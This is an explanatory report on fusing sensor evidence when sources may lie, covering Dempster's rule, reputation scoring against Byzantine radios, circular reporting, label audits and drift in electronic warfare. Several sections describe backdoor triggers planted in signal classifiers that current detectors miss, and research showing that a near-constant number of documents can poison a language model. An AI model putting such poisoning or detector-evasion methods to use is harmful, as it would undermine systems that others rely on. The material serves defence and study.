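The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can give full belief to an answer that every source rated as unlikely. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives his example, in which one source assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C, and another assigns 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C. If A is an aircraft, B a decoy and C a small drone, the sources overlap only on the drone, and multiplying their beliefs in it gives 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and divides the drone's 0.01 by the 0.01 that remains, which gives the drone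 a belief of 1.

*An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* points out that the rule gives the third answer all the belief, no matter how little each source gave it, and that it divides zero by zero if the sources have no answer in common.

One reply is that Dempster's rule correctly combines inputs that are wrong. The first source assigned no belief to "decoy" or "unknown", which amounts to calling a decoy impossible. The second ruled out an aircraft in the same way. If both sources are completely reliable, only the drone remains possible. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same zeros, so the problem is not specific to Dempster's rule.

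No real sensor justifies such certainty, and a little doubt changes the result. If both sources are given a reliability of 0.9, aircraft and decoy get 0.41 each, the drone 0.13 and unknown 0.05. At a reliability of 0.99, the drone still leads with 0.40. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, works through a medical version based on a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni. The two leading diagnoses each keep a plausibility of 0.99, while the third has about 0.02. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That is true, but no engineer should want to keep the original's assumption that two contradictory sources are both infallible.

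Others accept the rule but would trust its result only when the conflict K is below a set limit. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that any limit is arbitrary, since a system with a limit of 0.70 would accept a result at 0.6999 and reject one at 0.7001. It would also narrowly reject the worked example above, which has a conflict of 0.72. But most alarms have an arbitrary threshold, and engineers can set this one by testing how often each level of conflict led to a wrong answer.

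Other replies handle the conflict differently. The table applies several rules to Zadeh's example. All the figures except those for averaging appear in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Drone 1 |
| Smets | Drone 0.01; conflict 0.99 |
| Yager | Drone 0.01; unknown 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Drone 0.01; "aircraft or decoy" 0.81; "aircraft or drone" 0.09; "decoy or drone" 0.09 |
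| Averaging | Aircraft 0.45; decoy 0.45; drone 0.10 |

Dubois and Prade's result is probably the most useful here, because it keeps the two leading answers and shows that the evidence doesn't settle which is right. Yager's rule is more cautious and, in the earlier example, would assign 0.18 to aircraft, 0.08 to decoy and 0.74 to unknown. Averaging avoids the paradox, but it never strengthens a conclusion when sources agree. If two sources each assign 0.9 to "aircraft", their average is still 0.9, whereas Dempster's rule raises the belief to 0.99.

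If a system expects deception, high conflict between its sources is worth keeping as a warning. It shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one, or whether the cause is noise, ignorance or deceit.

### Reliability learned from past agreement

*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) describes two ways to estimate β. Engineers can test a source on objects whose identity they know and record its mistakes in a table called a confusion matrix. When they do not know the objects' identities, they can measure how much the source conflicts with the others and lower its reliability accordingly. The second method is often the only one available in the field, because nobody confirms what most signals were.

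Much of the research on learned reliability concerns cooperative spectrum sensing. In this civilian technique, radios without a licence for a frequency band share measurements to find out whether the licensed user is transmitting, and they may use the band if it is free. Each radio usually reports to a fusion centre, which decides for the group.

*Preserving the Location Privacy of Secondary Users in Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2018) uses a method called Beta reputation, which keeps a positive and a negative count for each member. In its standard form, a member with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones has the score

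(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A new member starts at 0.5. The centre turns the scores into voting weights, so members with poor records gradually lose influence.

An opponent can exploit this by reporting honestly at first. After 98 good reports, a member's score is 99/100, or 0.99. If it then lies ten times, its score is still 99/110, or 0.90. It would take 98 lies in all to bring the score back to 0.5. The opponent may lose very little by reporting honestly on signals that do not matter, and may need only one lie to succeed.

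Giving old reports less weight makes the score react faster. If each count shrinks by 10% before every new report, a member with a long honest record scores 0.92 and drops below 0.5 after seven lies in a row. But the score also recovers quickly, and thirteen honest reports bring it back above 0.8. *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes attackers who exploit this. They calculate how suspicious they look, lie while that figure is low, and otherwise report truthfully until it falls again. They need to know the other members' reports to do this, which is a demanding assumption but not an absurd one on a shared radio channel.

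Agreement is also poor evidence of accuracy when several sources share a weakness. If a replayed echo fools two radars, they outvote the infrared camera that correctly detects nothing there, and the system then trusts the camera less. After enough such cases, the system learns to ignore its only independent sensor.

Starting with members known to be honest avoids part of this problem. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a scheme that at first relies only on trusted members' reports. The trusted members need protection because every other member's reputation depends on them.

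### Networks in which some members lie

Engineers call a member that sends false reports "Byzantine". In spectrum sensing, it may report that a busy band is free, so that the group interferes with the licensed user, or that a free band is busy, so that it can have the band to itself. In a military network, the equivalent would be to hide an enemy radar or report one that doesn't exist. Military researchers take this threat seriously. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* describes US Army work on AI that must keep functioning when opponents have infiltrated its sensors.

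How many liars can a fusion centre tolerate? *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) gives a simple model. A fraction α of the members are compromised. Each changes "busy" to "free" with probability P₀₁, and "free" to "busy" with probability P₁₀. A report picked at random then reads "busy" with probability 1 − αP₀₁ if the member measured a busy band, and αP₁₀ if it measured a free one. The two are equal when

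α · (P₀₁ + P₁₀) = 1

A report has no value when it is just as likely to read "busy" whether the channel is busy or idle. Liars who reverse every report create this condition when they make up half the network, but those who reverse only half their reports, to attract less suspicion, would need to make up all of it.

Members who sense the band more accurately can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues give the critical fraction for liars who always reverse their reports as

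α = d_H / (d_H + d_B)

where *d* is the probability of detecting a real transmission minus the probability of a false alarm, for honest members (H) and Byzantine ones (B). If honest members have d = 0.6 and the liars raise theirs to 0.9 by sharing measurements, the limit falls from 50% to 40%. Both formulas apply to a centre that cannot tell its members apart, so a centre that knows some of them to be honest can do better.

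When sources report numbers instead of yes or no, the choice of average matters. If four accurate receivers place a radar 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 kilometres away and a fifth reports 60, the mean is about 28 kilometres, while the median, or middle value, is 20.1. A false report from the fifth receiver could move the mean by any amount. Statisticians call the largest share of bad values that an estimate can withstand its breakdown point, which is zero for the mean and just under half for the median. If three of the five receivers reported 60, the median would also be 60.

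Taking the median relies on honest members observing roughly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues note that this holds only over a small area, and that terrain and buildings make honest reports differ. If one receiver on a ridge detects a low-flying aircraft and four in the valley do not, the median discards the only correct report. Defences for larger areas therefore adjust members' reports for distance and signal loss along the path before comparing them, which requires knowing each member's position.

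Noise also makes liars harder to detect. A centre might exclude any member that disagrees with the group more than five times in 20 rounds. An honest member that disagrees 10% of the time because of noise then has about a 1% chance of being excluded. A liar that disagrees half the time has only a 2% chance of avoiding exclusion, but one that disagrees 20% of the time has an 80% chance. A stricter limit would catch more of the liars that disagree less often, but it would also exclude more honest members in poor positions.

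Networks without a fusion centre are more exposed to lying members. Members exchange estimates with their neighbours over many rounds, and a liar can add a small error in each. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who compute the largest deviation their neighbours' detector will accept, then send it. A liar can also tell different neighbours different things. In a group of three, an honest member may hear "aircraft" from one neighbour, while the second claims that the first told it "decoy". The honest member cannot tell which neighbour is lying. For this reason, a network whose members cannot sign their messages can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of them lie.

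Many of these defences have been proposed, but the evidence for them is limited. According to Zhang and colleagues, defences that compare members with the group's decision or average had dealt only with simple attackers, who act alone and lie every time. The 2025 model still has attackers distort their reports independently with fixed probabilities. Some civilian defences make lying unprofitable, which is no use against an enemy who will accept a loss to cause damage.

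Spectrum sensing also usually assumes that the signal itself is genuine. In electronic warfare, every member of a network may accurately report a signal that comes from a decoy transmitter. Taking the median of five such reports does not expose the decoy, so a network protected against members that send false reports still needs sensors that fail in different ways.

### Circular reporting

When sources contradict each other, a system has a reason to check them. Circular reporting removes that reason by making one report look like several that agree. For example, an aircraft might identify a radar and tell a command post, which passes the report to a ship. The ship includes it in its own summary, which the aircraft then receives. The aircraft now appears to have confirmation from a ship that never detected the radar.

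Counting the same reading more than once greatly inflates confidence. If a reading favors one radar over the alternative by ten to one, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of that radar is 91%. Counting the reading three times multiplies the odds by 1,000 and raises the probability to 99.9%. Dempster's rule similarly raises a belief of 0.9 to 0.999. A check for conflict won't catch the error because the copies agree, and a median treats them as a majority. A reputation system may also raise the scores of members who pass the copies on, because those members agree with the group.

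*Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), a report from the office of NATO's chief scientist on a decade of the alliance's research, says that current operational processes cannot automatically detect circular reporting. It also lists credibility assessment as a gap. The report finds that combining several sources indicates a threat better than relying on one. This benefit depends on the information actually coming from different sources.

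The most direct remedy for circular reporting is to label each original observation with its sensor and time, and to keep that label on every report derived from it. A receiver can then count each observation once, however many routes it took. This fails if a relay strips the labels, an analyst rewords the report, or an opponent forges the labels.

Without labels, a system can combine reports more cautiously. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing its products with a joint assignment that describes how the sources depend on each other, but somebody has to supply that description. For position estimates, covariance intersection avoids assuming independence. Combining two estimates that each have an error of 30 metres would reduce the error to 21 metres if they were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 30. That is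 correct if the second estimate was a copy of the first, but it wastes some information if the second was a new measurement.

Granak and colleagues report another option from a 2020 NATO workshop, accepting data only from a known repository. The participants thought this might be too restrictive. It would also not help if the repository had stored the same report more than once.

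## How can a system doubt what it was trained on?

An air force can record an enemy radar only when the enemy transmits. The radar's operators choose when to do that, in which modes and with whom in range, so they supply much of the data the air force uses to build its emitter library and train its classifiers. A full record of a recording's provenance (where it came from and who has handled it) can prove that the recording is authentic, but not that the radar will behave the same way in a war. The operators can leave a gap in the library by withholding a wartime mode, or add a false pattern by staging a misleading exercise.

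A radar's operators also know part of what the system has learned. In 2018 Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." Someone who holds the training set can train a similar classifier, search for signals it gets wrong, and see which kinds of signal are missing from the set. Good data are so hard to get that organisations share many datasets widely, according to the same article. The radar's operators may not need a copy, because they have logs of what they transmitted and can often work out when a foreign aircraft was listening.

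Reading a dataset doesn't change it, so engineers can't tell by inspecting it whether an opponent has read it. They can keep some recordings secret and test the classifier against an attacker who has all the others.

### What a signature proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes that number. An analyst can compute a recording's hash on the day it arrives and again before training to detect any alteration in between. The analyst can also create a digital signature by combining the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed. Signed entries for the receiver, the time, the label and every later change give an auditor the recording's history.

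Official advice relies heavily on such records. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it covers three risks (the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift) and sets out ten steps for handling data. CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025) lists digital signatures, provenance tracking and trusted infrastructure among the main recommendations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) names defence companies and the owners of national security systems among the intended readers.

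A signature protects a recording only from the moment somebody signs it. It can reveal that an intruder later edited labels or swapped files, but not that a label was already wrong or that the antenna received a false signal. The attack in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* exploits this gap. Partly because breaking into a guarded dataset is difficult, the attacker alters signals before transmission, so the hash of every received file would still match. The attack also needs false labels, and a signed record of who assigned each label would help investigators trace them.

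Automatic checks on incoming data have a similar weakness. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, recommends gateways that reject data in the wrong format or with values outside an accepted range. He has an interest in this advice, as chief architect at a cybersecurity company, but such gateways would catch corrupted files. They would still let through a planted signal with ordinary values, because they check whether data is unusual, not whether it is false.

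### Auditing the labels

A label audit usually starts with a random sample. If a share *p* of the recordings have wrong labels, the chance that a check of *n* recordings finds at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of recordings are mislabelled, an audit of 200 has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of finding at least one error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 checks. An auditor who finds no errors in 200 recordings can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. A set of 100,000 recordings could still contain nearly 1,500 wrong labels.

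The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who notices only half of them has a 39% chance of finding one in 200 checks, not 63%. Errors are easy to miss in this field. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, point out that people cannot interpret a radar echo at a glance, as they can a photograph. When unwanted echoes from the sea or the ground are strong, even experts struggle to label consistently. A second look at the same echo may therefore repeat the first mistake, so an independent source, such as a ship's reported position, is a better check.

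Random sampling from the whole dataset is also a poor way to find recordings that an opponent has planted. If he plants 100 among a million, 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding any. Sampling each label separately works better, because an opponent who wants one particular wrong answer will usually plant recordings that share a label. Suppose his 100 are among 1,000 recordings labelled as a fishing boat's radar. One in ten recordings under that label is then planted, and 30 random checks there have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Checking 30 recordings under each of 500 labels takes 15,000 checks, which is a lot of expert time but far less than checking everything.

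### Training despite wrong labels

Engineers can also reduce the damage from undiscovered labeling errors. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the label in the file. If the network gives 99% to the true label and 1% to a wrong label in the file, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.01 if the file had the true label. This large loss pushes the network strongly toward the wrong label.

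Zang and colleagues use a symmetric loss instead. For any prediction f(x), the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C:

Σₖ ℓ(f(x), k) = C

Suppose a label is wrong with probability φ, and the errors fall evenly on the other labels. The average loss for a signal whose true label is *y* is then

(1 − φ·K/(K − 1)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + φ·C/(K − 1)

The second term is the same for every classifier. If φ is below (K − 1)/K, the bracket is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on the faulty labels also has the lowest loss on the correct labels. This limit is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten.

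Zang and colleagues tested this on recorded sea echoes after deliberately changing some of the training labels. Their network had only two classes, target and sea clutter, so the limit was 50% wrong labels. It stayed fairly accurate below that level but got much worse near it, while networks with ordinary losses declined markedly as label errors increased. The method worked less well in rough seas.

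The guarantee assumes ideal training on unlimited data, and it probably does not cover deliberate mislabeling. If some signals are more likely to be mislabeled than others, the two-class proof requires the chance of a wrong label to be below 50% for every signal. An opponent who plants a backdoor mislabels every planted signal that carries the trigger, so the chance of a wrong label for signals with the trigger is close to 100%. Analysts who always mistake an unusual mode of one radar for a different radar cause the same problem by accident. The method might still work even then, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zang and colleagues did not test it against a planted trigger.

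*SEI-SHIELD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise individual transmitters by their hardware, and removes suspect recordings before the final training. A network first learns, without labels, to give similar descriptions to altered versions of the same recording. The software then compares each recording with its 20 nearest neighbours and sets it aside if fewer than about 40% of them share its label. In three further rounds, it restores set-aside recordings if a classifier trained on the rest predicts their labels with enough confidence.

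The table compares this with ordinary training on recordings from 16 software radios and from four other transmitters. It shows accuracy on correctly labeled test signals.

| Wrong training labels | 16 radios, ordinary | 16 radios, SEI-SHIELD | 4 transmitters, ordinary | 4 transmitters, SEI-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 78.3% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 96.8% |
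| 30% | 77.2% | 91.3% | 77.6% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 41.9% | 55.4% | 40.3% | 78.6% |

The filter slightly lowers accuracy on clean data because it also discards some good recordings. With 30% of labels wrong, it beats the best competing method by about 14 points on the 16 radios and by 5 on the four transmitters. The exact figures are less certain because each comes from a single random seed. On the four transmitters, ordinary training scored higher with 30% of labels wrong (77.6%) than with 20% (67.8%), which must be partly luck.

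Zhang and colleagues spread the errors evenly among the other labels and describe this as a worst case. An opponent who can choose the errors would get more of them past the filter. If he plants 21 nearly identical recordings with the same false label, each has 20 neighbours with that label, and the filter keeps them all.

### Simulated signals against real ones

To check a simulator, engineers can train a second classifier to tell simulated signals from real recordings of the same radar. If it is right only about half the time on new signals, as it would be by guessing, it has found no difference. With 1,000 test signals, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% is good evidence that the simulator gets something wrong. To find out whether the error matters, engineers can train an emitter classifier on simulated signals and test it on real ones.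 This test requires real recordings, so they can't run it for the unrecorded modes they most need to simulate.

A network trained on real recordings can also learn the wrong features. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which networks trained on raw signals confused a transmitter's hardware traits with features of its surroundings and of the signal pattern. An attacker can exploit that confusion, and confidence thresholds alone do not prevent it. Engineers can look for the problem by keeping whole days, places or receivers out of the training data and testing the network on them. A network that has learned to recognise the place will do badly on recordings from a new one.

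### Looking for planted examples

*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) introduced backdoor attacks on classifiers that recognise a radio signal's modulation. The researchers took signals of one type, rotated their phase by a fixed angle and relabelled them as another type. Altering 100 signals, a tenth of the set, was enough to make the classifier give the false label to more than 90% of later signals with the same rotation. Accuracy on ordinary signals barely changed, even when they altered 400.

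The attack in *Physical Backdoor Attack* hides its trigger in ordinary distortion. A radio's amplifier clips any part of a signal that exceeds its limit. The attacker slightly raises the parts just below the limit so that the amplifier clips them as well, and the extra distortion becomes the trigger. In a simulation with 10,000 signals, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time after altering 5% of them. The 2019 attack had to alter 12% to do as well in the same simulation. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed within about 2% of that of a model without the backdoor.

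Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, placed a trigger in the part of the signal that most influences the classifier. They assume an attacker who has the training data but does not know the classifier's design, which is close to Sadler's warning. The altered part makes up about 4% of each signal's length, so this figure can't be compared with the other two, which are shares of the training set.

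| Trigger | Amount altered | Success | Could the defences find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated phase (2019) | 10% of signals | Over 90% | One of two searches separated the planted signals |
| Amplifier clipping (2026) | 5% of signals | About 95% | Three defences failed |
| Most influential part (2026) | 4% of each signal's length | 69% to 80%, depending on noise | Three defences failed |

The two 2026 papers tested the same three defences, which date from 2018 and 2019. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every kind of signal. A label that needs a much smaller change than the others may have a backdoor. STRIP disturbs an incoming signal in many ways and flags it if the label stays the same, since an ordinary signal's label should vary unless a trigger is fixing it. Activation clustering groups signals by the network's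 internal responses, on the assumption that planted signals form their own group.

None of the three defences detected the clipping trigger. The highest Neural Cleanse score was 1.13, below the alarm level of 2. STRIP's measure of variation averaged 1.83 for ordinary signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and clustering found no clear groups. *Physical Backdoor Attack* attributes this to the clipping looking like distortion that amplifiers produce anyway. The same defences did catch another published attack, with a Neural Cleanse score of 2.6, so they can work, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the data are clean. The two papers report the same Neural Cleanse range and the same 54% detection confidence for STRIP, even though the triggers differ, so it is safer to count these as one result.

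Clustering looked much better in 2019, when Davaslioglu and Sagduyu separated clean signals from planted ones with more than 98% accuracy. However, their last step was to train a classifier on the grouped signals, which requires examples already labeled as clean or planted, and a defender would not have those. The result shows that the two kinds of signal look different inside the network, but not that a defender could have found the planted ones. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also tried to blur the trigger by rotating the training signals at random. This cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when they rotated the test signals too.

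Newer defences for radio and radar data, such as SEI-SHIELD and the symmetric loss, deal with scattered labelling errors. *Physical Backdoor Attack* leaves a defence against its own trigger to future work. Attacks on these classifiers currently appear to be more advanced than the published methods for detecting them.

The attacks may be harder to carry out in the field than in these tests. In all three, the attacker changes the labels as well as the signals. But an air force's own analysts label the enemy radar signals it intercepts, so an opponent would have to trick them into choosing the wrong label. The opponent might transmit a convincing copy of a civilian radar signal with a small trigger added, let the analysts label it as civilian, and later add the same trigger to a warship's radar signal. None of the three studies tested this.

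### A small number may be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a large language model depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

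If signal classifiers behaved the same way, collecting more recordings would make an attack harder to find without weakening it. An audit of 200 recordings would almost certainly include at least one of 100 planted in a set of 1,000, but would usually miss all 100 in a set of a million.

There are good reasons to doubt that the finding carries over to radio. Noise, reflections and the receiver all alter a radio trigger, whereas a written trigger reaches the model unchanged. A signal classifier also learns from labels that analysts assign and may check, while a language model learns to predict unlabelled text. The training sets differ greatly in size as well. The three radio studies do not settle the matter, because they varied the share of planted signals or the noise, and none held the number of planted signals fixed while the training set grew. An engineer planning an audit should therefore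 consider both possibilities, particularly since the defender is worse off if a fixed number of planted signals is enough.

### Drift from the library

Data that were correct when checked can become wrong later. Engineers detect this by comparing the library with recent signals over many interceptions. Suppose an entry gives a radar's pulse interval as 1,000 microseconds, and individual measurements vary by about 2. A single reading of 1,001 is within normal variation. But an average of 1,001 over 100 independent interceptions is five standard errors from the entry (2/√100 is 0.2), which is very unlikely to be chance, even if every reading lies within the recorded limits. If the intervals of all emitters have lengthened in the same proportion, the receiver's clock is probably at fault. If only one has changed, the cause is more likely to be that radar.

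Blake recommends tracking a model's accuracy against fixed thresholds and retraining it when accuracy falls. He warns that retraining on unvalidated data could leave the model wrong for weeks or months. An electronic-warfare system's accuracy in the field is also largely unknown, because nobody confirms the identity of most signals it receives. The system can measure how far its inputs have changed, but the size of the change doesn't determine whether its answers are still right.

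Engineers also have to choose what to compare the signals with. If a radar's operators shift its frequency by 1 megahertz a week and the library updates itself every week, each comparison shows a change of only 1 megahertz. A comparison with a copy of the library frozen six months earlier shows the full change of 26 megahertz, but not the reason for it.

### A readiness rating for data

A commander sending an autonomous aircraft on a mission needs a summary of these checks. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, propose one for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones, with electronic warfare as the example. They note that the US Army rates the readiness of its Patriot air-defence units by maintenance and equipment, although several Patriot friendly-fire incidents involved too much trust in the automation. Their tool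 rates the aircraft's data as high, medium or low risk on seven criteria: security, trust, architecture, understanding, accessibility, visibility and interoperability.

Under "data understanding", they ask how to train a machine to "suspect the truthfulness of its input and even its own training". They consider giving the aircraft built-in tests of validity but object that an opponent could learn to deceive any standard test. They prefer to rely on electronic-warfare experts. They rate having experts review the aircraft's performance from a distance as medium risk, and deploying experts near the front as the lowest risk, because experts there can update the aircraft directly without a vulnerable data link.

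The proposal is sensible about who should examine the data, and it would at least make a commander ask about the data. But it reports no trial, and most of its ratings describe how an organisation handles data, not how often the data are right. Data get the best security rating if their encryption can resist quantum computers and the best trust rating if they are properly tagged, so a set of staged enemy transmissions could get both. Experts near the front might notice the deception, but it could also fool them, and they would have less time to check. The rating would be more informative if it included measured results, such as the error rate in the last label audit and the time since anyone compared the library with live signals.

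### Learning in the field

An autonomous system that retrains itself during a mission has no time for most of these audits. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* describes a US Navy project on sensors that train continuously, without supervision, while they operate. The Navy wanted to exploit blind spots in how an adversary's sensors learn, including through training attacks that the adversary cannot detect, and to protect its own sensors from the same methods. The project summary lists milestones up to 2023 but no test results.

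Quarantine is the simplest protection. The system stores a new example, along with how it obtained the label, but does not train on it until there is independent support. That support might come from a different kind of sensor, a recording by another aircraft in another place, or an analyst's approval. *Big Bad Data* describes a version of this at the NSA, where analysts mark the software's findings with a thumbs up or down and the software learns from their verdicts. *Unmasking the Spectrum with Artificial Intelligence*, by three US officers (Florenzen, Shulkitas and Bair, 2019), suggests another check, which is to weigh broad snapshots from many sensors against "deep" data, the detailed history of a single target. A new example that contradicts a long history should stay in quarantine longer than one that extends it, although a radar's first use of a wartime mode may also contradict its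 history.

Engineers can also limit how much the system changes in each update. Suppose it separates two radars by frequency, with the boundary at 9,400 megahertz, and an opponent wants to move the boundary to 9,420. If each update can move it by at most 1 megahertz, he needs 20 updates. With one update a day, analysts have almost three weeks to notice. With one a minute, they have 20 minutes. A limit on each step therefore only slows him down, and the system also needs a limit on the total change:

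‖w − w₀‖ ≤ R

w is the model's current settings, w₀ is the settings that people last approved, and R is the greatest distance allowed between them. If R is 5 megahertz in this example, the opponent can never move the model to 9,420. But if the radar really has moved by 20 megahertz, the system cannot follow it until somebody approves a new model.

If the system still learns something false, it can return to an earlier model. This requires saved copies, a fixed set of trusted recordings for testing them, and a log of what each version learned from. A drop in accuracy on the trusted recordings is a clear reason to go back, but a backdoor causes no such drop, so the log is more useful in that case. Once an investigator has identified one planted example, the log shows which versions learned from it, and engineers can restore the last version from before it was used. The software the company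 Vadum developed in the Navy project keeps a lasting record of each jammer's observed behaviour and the conclusions drawn from it, which could serve a similar purpose. Going back also discards everything true the system has learned since, unless engineers retrain it on the examples they still trust.

All these protections cost time. Suppose learning a genuine new signal at once is worth 1 unit, while learning a planted one costs 10. If the chance that the signal is planted is *q*, learning at once pays only when

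(1 − q) · 1 > q · 10

which means that *q* must be below about 9%. Suppose *q* is 30%, and an independent check passes 90% of genuine signals and 20% of planted ones. A signal that passes then has an 8.7% chance of being planted, and the system should learn it. If the opponent has studied the check and can get 40% of his signals through, the figure is 16%, and it should wait. These costs are invented, and in practice nobody knows *q*, but the calculation shows how much depends on the opponent's knowledge of the check.

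Haigh warns that a missile radar's wartime mode can kill before anyone has recorded it twice, and a rule that requires two recordings would be useless against such a mode. The system can partly avoid this problem by treating the signal as a possible threat for the rest of the mission without adding it to the permanent library. It can therefore act on evidence that a signal is dangerous sooner than on evidence that it is harmless, because mistaking a threat for a harmless signal may lead to the loss of an aircraft, while the opposite mistake usually wastes some jamming power and forces a detour. An opponent who knew this rule could fake enough threats to keep the system from responding to real ones, so the temporary entries would need an expiry date and a limit on their number.

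## What changes when the opponent wants to be believed?

An opponent who wants a signal to be believed will remove whatever might make it look strange, so an alarm for unfamiliar signals will miss the best deceptions. The system also has to consider who else might have sent a normal-looking signal.

### Deceit as a hypothesis of its own

Suppose a system near a coast receives a clean signal that matches a fishing boat's radar. The table lists three possible explanations with invented probabilities, and shows the results of applying Bayes' rule to them.

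| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of producing this signal | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 90% | 0.9 | 98.1% |
| Warship using its own radar | 8% | 0.001 | 0.01% |
| Warship imitating the boat | 2% | 0.8 | 1.9% |

Including the third row raises the system's probability of a warship from about 0.01% to 1.9%, an increase of about 200 times. A longer or cleaner recording would hardly change the 1.9%, because a real boat and a good imitation would both produce a close match.

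The two explanations make different predictions about other evidence, such as speed. Suppose the vessel is moving at 25 knots, which a fishing boat does 1% of the time and a warship 30%. The probability of an imitation then rises to 37%. A system that had only the first two rows would still be 99.7% sure that it had found an unusually fast fishing boat, because it would have no imitation hypothesis for the speed to support.

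### How common are lies?

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive signals and also raises an alarm on 5% of genuine ones. If *p* is the share of signals that are deceptive, the probability that an alarm is right is

P(deceit | alarm) = 0.95·p / (0.95·p + 0.05·(1 − p))

A detector that flags 95% of deceptive signals also flags 5% of genuine ones. If 1% of signals are deceptive, then out of 10,000 signals it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. If 30% are deceptive, the same detector raises 2,850 correct alarms and 350 false ones, and 89% of its alarms are right.

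The starting share *p*, called the prior or base rate, is hard to find. *Military Deception*, in the Journal of Information Warfare, puts the share of military operations that involve deception at 30–53%, well below earlier estimates of over 80%. This rate applies to whole operations, and most signals in a deceptive operation may still be honest. If 40% of operations involve deception and 2% of the signals in those operations are false, the prior for a single signal is 0.8%. Confirming one false signal establishes that the operation is deceptive, which raises the prior for the next signal to 2%.

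Records of earlier missions could also supply a prior, but they include only the deceptions that someone discovered. If analysts confirmed ten false signals in 1,000 and usually discover half, the true number was nearer 20, but their actual discovery rate is unknown. Intelligence about how many decoys an opponent has bought may be a better guide.

The system may not need an exact value for *p*. With this detector, an alarm is more likely right than wrong whenever *p* is above 5%. An estimate of 10% to 40% is therefore enough to tell whether an alarm is probably right, but an estimate of 1% to 20% isn't, because *p* could be on either side of 5%.

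The detector's 95% is also less certain than it looks, because it was measured on the deceptions in some past test. If an opponent studies the detector, it might then catch only 10% of his deceptive signals. With a prior of 30%, an alarm would then raise the chance of deceit to 46%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 29%, which is almost no reassurance.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before anyone tried to automate it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised an eight-step procedure for it, which *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes as a way to overcome some limits of human judgement and leave an audit trail. The analyst makes a table with every plausible explanation along the top and the evidence down the side, then considers how each piece of evidence bears on all the explanations, rather than choosing a favourite and collecting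 support for it, as people more often do. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well cannot help to choose between them, however much of it there is.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worried that the procedure could make analysts easier to deceive. They objected that when analysts judge how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, the procedure does not require them to ask how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. In their example, inspectors detect krypton gas in a country, which the paper describes as a by-product of uranium enrichment. (Krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose the prior probability of a weapons programme is 10%, and inspectors would detect krypton 90% of the time if there were a programme and 60%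 of the time if there were not. Detecting it then raises the probability of a programme only to 14%. The government might even release the gas deliberately, as an inexpensive way to frighten its neighbours.

Stech and Elsässer therefore add deception to the list of hypotheses and estimate two probabilities for each piece of evidence E:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

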